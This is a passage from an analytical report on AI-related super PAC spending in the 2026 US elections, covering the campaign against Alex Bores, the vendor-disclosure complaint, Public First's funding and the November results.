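Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group partly funded by AI skeptics, thought the two ads worked together. In his view, the first made clear that Bores was in trouble for regulating AI, and the second showed how bad the trouble could be. "Their goal … is to scare other legislators into submission," Billen told Scola.

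The timing of the spending supports him. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) attributes the network's opposition largely to the stronger version of the RAISE Act that Bores wanted, and notes that the network came to support the version Hochul signed. But by the May complaint, months after Hochul signed the law, the network had spent only about $2.4 million against Bores, and it went on to spend about $8.2 million. Most of the money therefore went to punish him for a law whose final version the network supported. Vlasto could reasonably answer that Bores would have pushed for stricter rules in Congress, and the network could have wanted both to punish him and to prevent that.

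Scola found some sign of fear among state legislators. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat in a group of about 20 tech-focused state legislators, called the campaign "terrifying," but said industry pressure had also made them more eager to help one another.

When the network released its first ad against Bores, it also released one supporting Chris Gober, the "MAGA warrior" in Koltai's account. Gober is a conservative lawyer who had helped Elon Musk set up a pro-Trump super PAC and was running for Congress in Texas on "ensuring America's AI dominance." He had little record on AI, and the ad promised only that he would promote "American technology investment" in the state. The network spent more than $700,000 on it, about six times what City & State reported for the first ad against Bores. Vlasto said the ad was meant to contrast with Bores's policy, but it never mentioned AI. Other candidates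 could still see how much the network was willing to spend on those who agreed with it.

### Hidden vendors and a fake critic

Campaign Legal Center's complaint concerns the companies the network paid. Think Big had sent 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent about 94 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no websites. Campaign Legal Center found no clients for either company outside the network. The new companies were listed as having supplied nearly everything a campaign could need, from polling to television ads.

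A super PAC must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. The FEC decided in 1983, in a case about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, that a committee needn't list its vendor's subcontractors if the vendor is a separate business that bargains at arm's length and expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail that test, and that the super PACs should therefore have named the firms that did the work. Those names matter because a super PAC and a candidate can coordinate illegally through a vendor they share.

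The evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, since the complaint doesn't establish who runs either company. The FEC may also take a narrower view of the law. In a 2022 case, three commissioners said a committee must report subcontractors only if the first company is merely a conduit. Campaign Legal Center disagrees, but it also says these two companies are conduits. About $10.5 million had passed through them at the time of the complaint. By late October the total was more than $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis.

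In June 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several anonymous X accounts tied to the nonprofit Build American AI. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer," posed as an AI critic and posted pro-China views and memes that promoted violence to stop AI. POLITICO later described the account as a "strawman for the arguments LTF felt the other side was making." Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was responsible but said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

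That may be true of the budget, but the fake account made the same case as the ads against Bores, that people who want AI regulation are extremists, and did so dishonestly by inventing an extremist. Lorenz had earlier reported that a campaign linked to the network paid influencers to warn about Chinese AI. The agency running that campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto. No such link has surfaced for the fake accounts.

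### Whether the money worked

Bores lost the primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman and former Nadler aide who won 39 percent of the vote. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million in spending by the two AI networks, with about $8.2 million against Bores and the remaining $13 million or so for him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gave a similar figure for the spending against him but put the spending for him at $19 million.

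Rogelberg counted all the super PACs that favor AI safety, while Sledge counted only Public First's side, which probably explains the difference. By either count, Bores's AI allies outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin and he still lost, so the result seems to be weak evidence that AI money wins elections.

Nathan Calvin, who had moved from the CAIS Action Fund to Encode AI, went further, arguing that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had at least $13 million in friendly advertising, and a little-known candidate would be expected to rise as voters learned who he was. Calvin also took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible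 for Bores' defeat. Lasher's co-sponsorship of the RAISE Act gave the network another reason to keep quiet.

The margin was so narrow that it is hard to rule out any explanation for the result. The $8 million in attack ads could easily have moved a few thousand votes, and so could the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to support Lasher, who was already the favorite. Separating these effects would take something like polling before and after each wave of ads, comparing voters who saw them with similar voters who didn't.

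The campaign failed if its aim was to get a friendlier member of Congress. Lasher also supports a moratorium on building data centers, and he told both AI companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from them. In Rogelberg's article, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says Public First also missed its goal of showing that it could elect a champion of AI regulation.

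Bores's defeat serves the aim of deterrence best, but deterrence is also the hardest aim to measure, because a legislator who has been scared off never introduces a bill. Early signs don't suggest much deterrence. While the network was still running ads against Bores, the Illinois legislature passed an AI safety bill that included third-party audits, which Bores had dropped from his own bill. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill after it passed but objected to the audits.

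## The groups that spent for AI regulation, and the November 2026 results

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First supplied most of the outside money that backed Bores. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded it with much the same structure as Leading the Future. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, works on policy, and its two super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The network wants AI developers to be more open about their most advanced systems, supports export controls on advanced AI chips, and opposes preemption of state AI laws.

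Carson told POLITICO that the fight over cryptocurrency had lacked a "countervailing voice." Nobody with money comparable to Fairshake's had been ready to defend a candidate who wanted strict rules, and Carson wanted Public First to defend such candidates in the fight over AI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, donated to candidates open to regulation for a similar reason.

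In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Early coverage described the gift as money for candidates, but Anthropic later said the money could not be used for election ads. Anthropic's gifts eventually reached $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics that cites POLITICO for the figure. Sledge reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

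Anthropic's money could help Public First Action spend more on elections despite the restriction on its use. Electoral politics can't be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, so a large gift for lobbying and public education lets the group spend more of other donors' money on elections. The gift can also pay for salaries and research that those donors would otherwise have to fund. Whether Public First Action used the money this way is unknown.

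Critics who side with the industry say groups like Public First serve Anthropic or belong to the "doomer" network that Vlasto accused Bores of joining. Curi reported that by October, Trump's allies had opened a new line of attack on Anthropic and on safety advocates connected to effective altruism. Eliosoff is in fact active in New York's effective altruism community, and Public First's positions are close to Anthropic's.

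Donors told Axios that they mainly feared industry money would silence candidates, and that party and specific policies mattered less. Some of the donors are also unlikely to be acting for Anthropic, including OpenAI employees, who would gain nothing obvious from helping a competitor. The charge that Anthropic influences Public First is easier to support than the charge that it controls the whole pro-regulation side.

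Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes a different criticism of both networks. It treats the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz as one small group buying influence over the rules for their own products. That is fair about their motives, since they all have money at stake. But it obscures that they are spending to get opposite laws on preemption, the subject of most of the dispute.

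### Three groups with different plans

Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, also spent against the industry's candidates. Gage calls them "AI populists" to distinguish them from Public First, whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The comparison below largely follows that guide.

| | Public First | Tomorrow Together | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
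| Money | Anthropic (to the nonprofit only), Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Democratic Party donors | AI industry employees, unions of teachers and professors |
| Party | Backs candidates in both parties | Opposed six Republicans in November | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat in November |
| Message | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so both parties should support binding rules | The problem is who controls AI, and Democrats should stand up to the industry | The same, with a focus on making AI money "politically toxic" |

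Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) by mid-October.

These plans can conflict. Public First needs Republican votes for AI rules because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and it put $15 million into a project aimed at conservatives. The other two groups want voters to see Democrats as the party that stands up to AI companies. If that works, Republicans have less reason to support AI rules. In Nebraska, Public First spent about $262,000 to support the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. Tech Oversight, which wants stricter rules for Big Tech, studied campaign ads in *The AI Election* (2026) and described one that attacked Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta.

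Guardrails Alliance also angered some Democrats by opposing Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus responded that Gomez had been fighting for AI safeguards. Some Democrats warned that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI, Curi reported.

### What each side spent

AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million of independent expenditures by November 6, according to figures that Gage took from a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer. Groups that favor regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million.

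Much of that gap comes from the Bores race. Without the roughly $19 million spent for him (by the broader count) and the $8.2 million spent against him, the totals would be about $25 million and $20 million.

Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Greg Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

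Other published totals differ, mostly because they measure different things:

- Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. It may include committees that Transformer's tracker leaves out, or handle late reports differently. For the South Carolina Senate race alone, Transformer's tracker showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network where press reports gave $4.8 million.
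- A figure of $250 million appears in several headlines, but it combines AI with cryptocurrency. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) attributes $170.5 million of it to crypto.
- Curi reported $48 million for the safety side alone in mid-October, more than Transformer's tracker showed three weeks later. The higher number includes money from individual donors as well as groups.
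- Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million, but this is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides. Some of it was still in the bank on election day. If the group counted Andreessen Horowitz's gifts as it did in its FEC complaint, it may also have counted some of them twice.

Transformer's tracker relies on independent expenditures, so it misses most issue advertising by nonprofits. Build American AI's ads for preemption wouldn't appear in it, and neither would anything Public First Action bought with Anthropic's money. Both sides therefore spent more than the tracker shows, but nobody outside the networks knows how much more.

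### Why the primary records look so good

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and most of the candidates they backed won. Transformer (2026) listed results for six of the most expensive House races that spring, and candidates the networks backed had won five of them. Think Big backed Melissa Bean, who won in Illinois, and Public First backed Valerie Foushee, who won in North Carolina. Think Big also backed Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in Illinois.

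But a network chooses its own races, so it can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The clearest example is Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were expected to be close, or about 56 percent. Its money can't have changed many results in the 74 races its candidates were already favored to win.

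Another reason to back a sure winner is that the new member of Congress may remember who helped. The help can also be cheap. Crypto super PACs, for example, spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats.

The AI networks' results look worse when measured by dollars than by number of candidates. By late October, Public First had spent about $23 million on primaries, more than half of it on Bores, who lost.

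### November

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cited an early Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changing hands. Later counts put the House number above 40.

POLITICO's post-election article, which Yahoo republished, cast the "AI doomers" as winners. Gage cites it mainly for an NBC exit poll, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in how they voted, and for the defeat of all 11 candidates that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election. "We showed our might," Carson told POLITICO. Leading the Future said that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares."

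The perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, was on both groups' lists, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of them were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. If each had a 90 percent chance of losing without any AI ads, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time. The chance is probably higher in practice, because a national swing affects every race at once. "Doomers" is also an odd name for these groups, since their complaint is mainly about who controls AI.

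The exit poll has problems too. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, reports the same 56 percent from Time as the share who called AI centers a "major" factor, and doesn't mention "crucial." Under either wording, someone angry about a nearby data center could give the same answer as someone who fears human extinction. Voters can also call several issues major, and the figure doesn't show which party AI helped.

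Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, Stan reported. It backed Republicans in three competitive races and lost all of them. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost. An ad attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

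Three losses are a small sample, partly because the networks mostly avoided contested seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher, since the $4.8 million spent in South Carolina alone is about 6 percent of Tech Influence Watch's total. Crypto groups took far bigger risks, including spending $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so combined results for AI and crypto groups mostly reflect crypto's races. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called.

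### Ads, the Democratic wave and data centers

Public First's network backed candidates from both parties, so its results help show whether party or support for AI rules mattered more. Its Democrats won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, while its Republicans lost, except for Ricketts. If support for AI rules had decided these races, more of the Republicans should have won. Party seems to have mattered more, though the Republicans' districts differed from the Democrats', which makes the comparison less reliable.

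The result in Florida's 25th District supports the same conclusion. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the wave because he was a Democrat, and it is the best single piece of evidence that Guardrails Alliance's campaign worked. But he had won by less than three points in 2022, well before AI money was an issue in House races.

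Anger over data centers is easier to establish than any effect of super PAC ads. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. They didn't have to choose a party on these measures, so the wave had much less effect on the results. The places that held the votes were probably more hostile to data centers than average, because people tend to organize a ballot measure where a project has already upset them. But a Gallup survey in May also found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

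It is less certain that this anger cost particular members of Congress their seats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters." It concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose, but to support that, it would need to show how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If most Republicans in close districts were boosters, most of the losers would be boosters even if no voter cared about AI.

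Candidates' own ads may have mattered more than the super PACs'. Tech Oversight found that Democrats used messages about holding tech companies accountable in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, with spending that some estimates put at $60 million, more than twice what the industry's super PACs spent. From 2020 to 2024, by its count, Democrats and their allies ran two ads that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to air them, so more than 130 campaigns would not all have chosen this one by accident. But campaigns in the same party share pollsters and copy one another, so their choices weren't independent, and a message can test well without changing many votes.

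Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI played a role but decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This seems the most reasonable view. Hashim still expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely, because the winners are more willing to pass it.

Politicians may also act on what they believe made candidates lose, even if they are wrong. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Axios before the election that it would test whether candidates who took AI money and opposed regulation lost, and whether people understood that as a central reason. That understanding could deter other politicians from opposing regulation, just as Leading the Future tried to deter them from supporting it by targeting Bores. On November 11, POLITICO reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri had become the highest-ranking Republican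 to back a nationwide moratorium on data centers.
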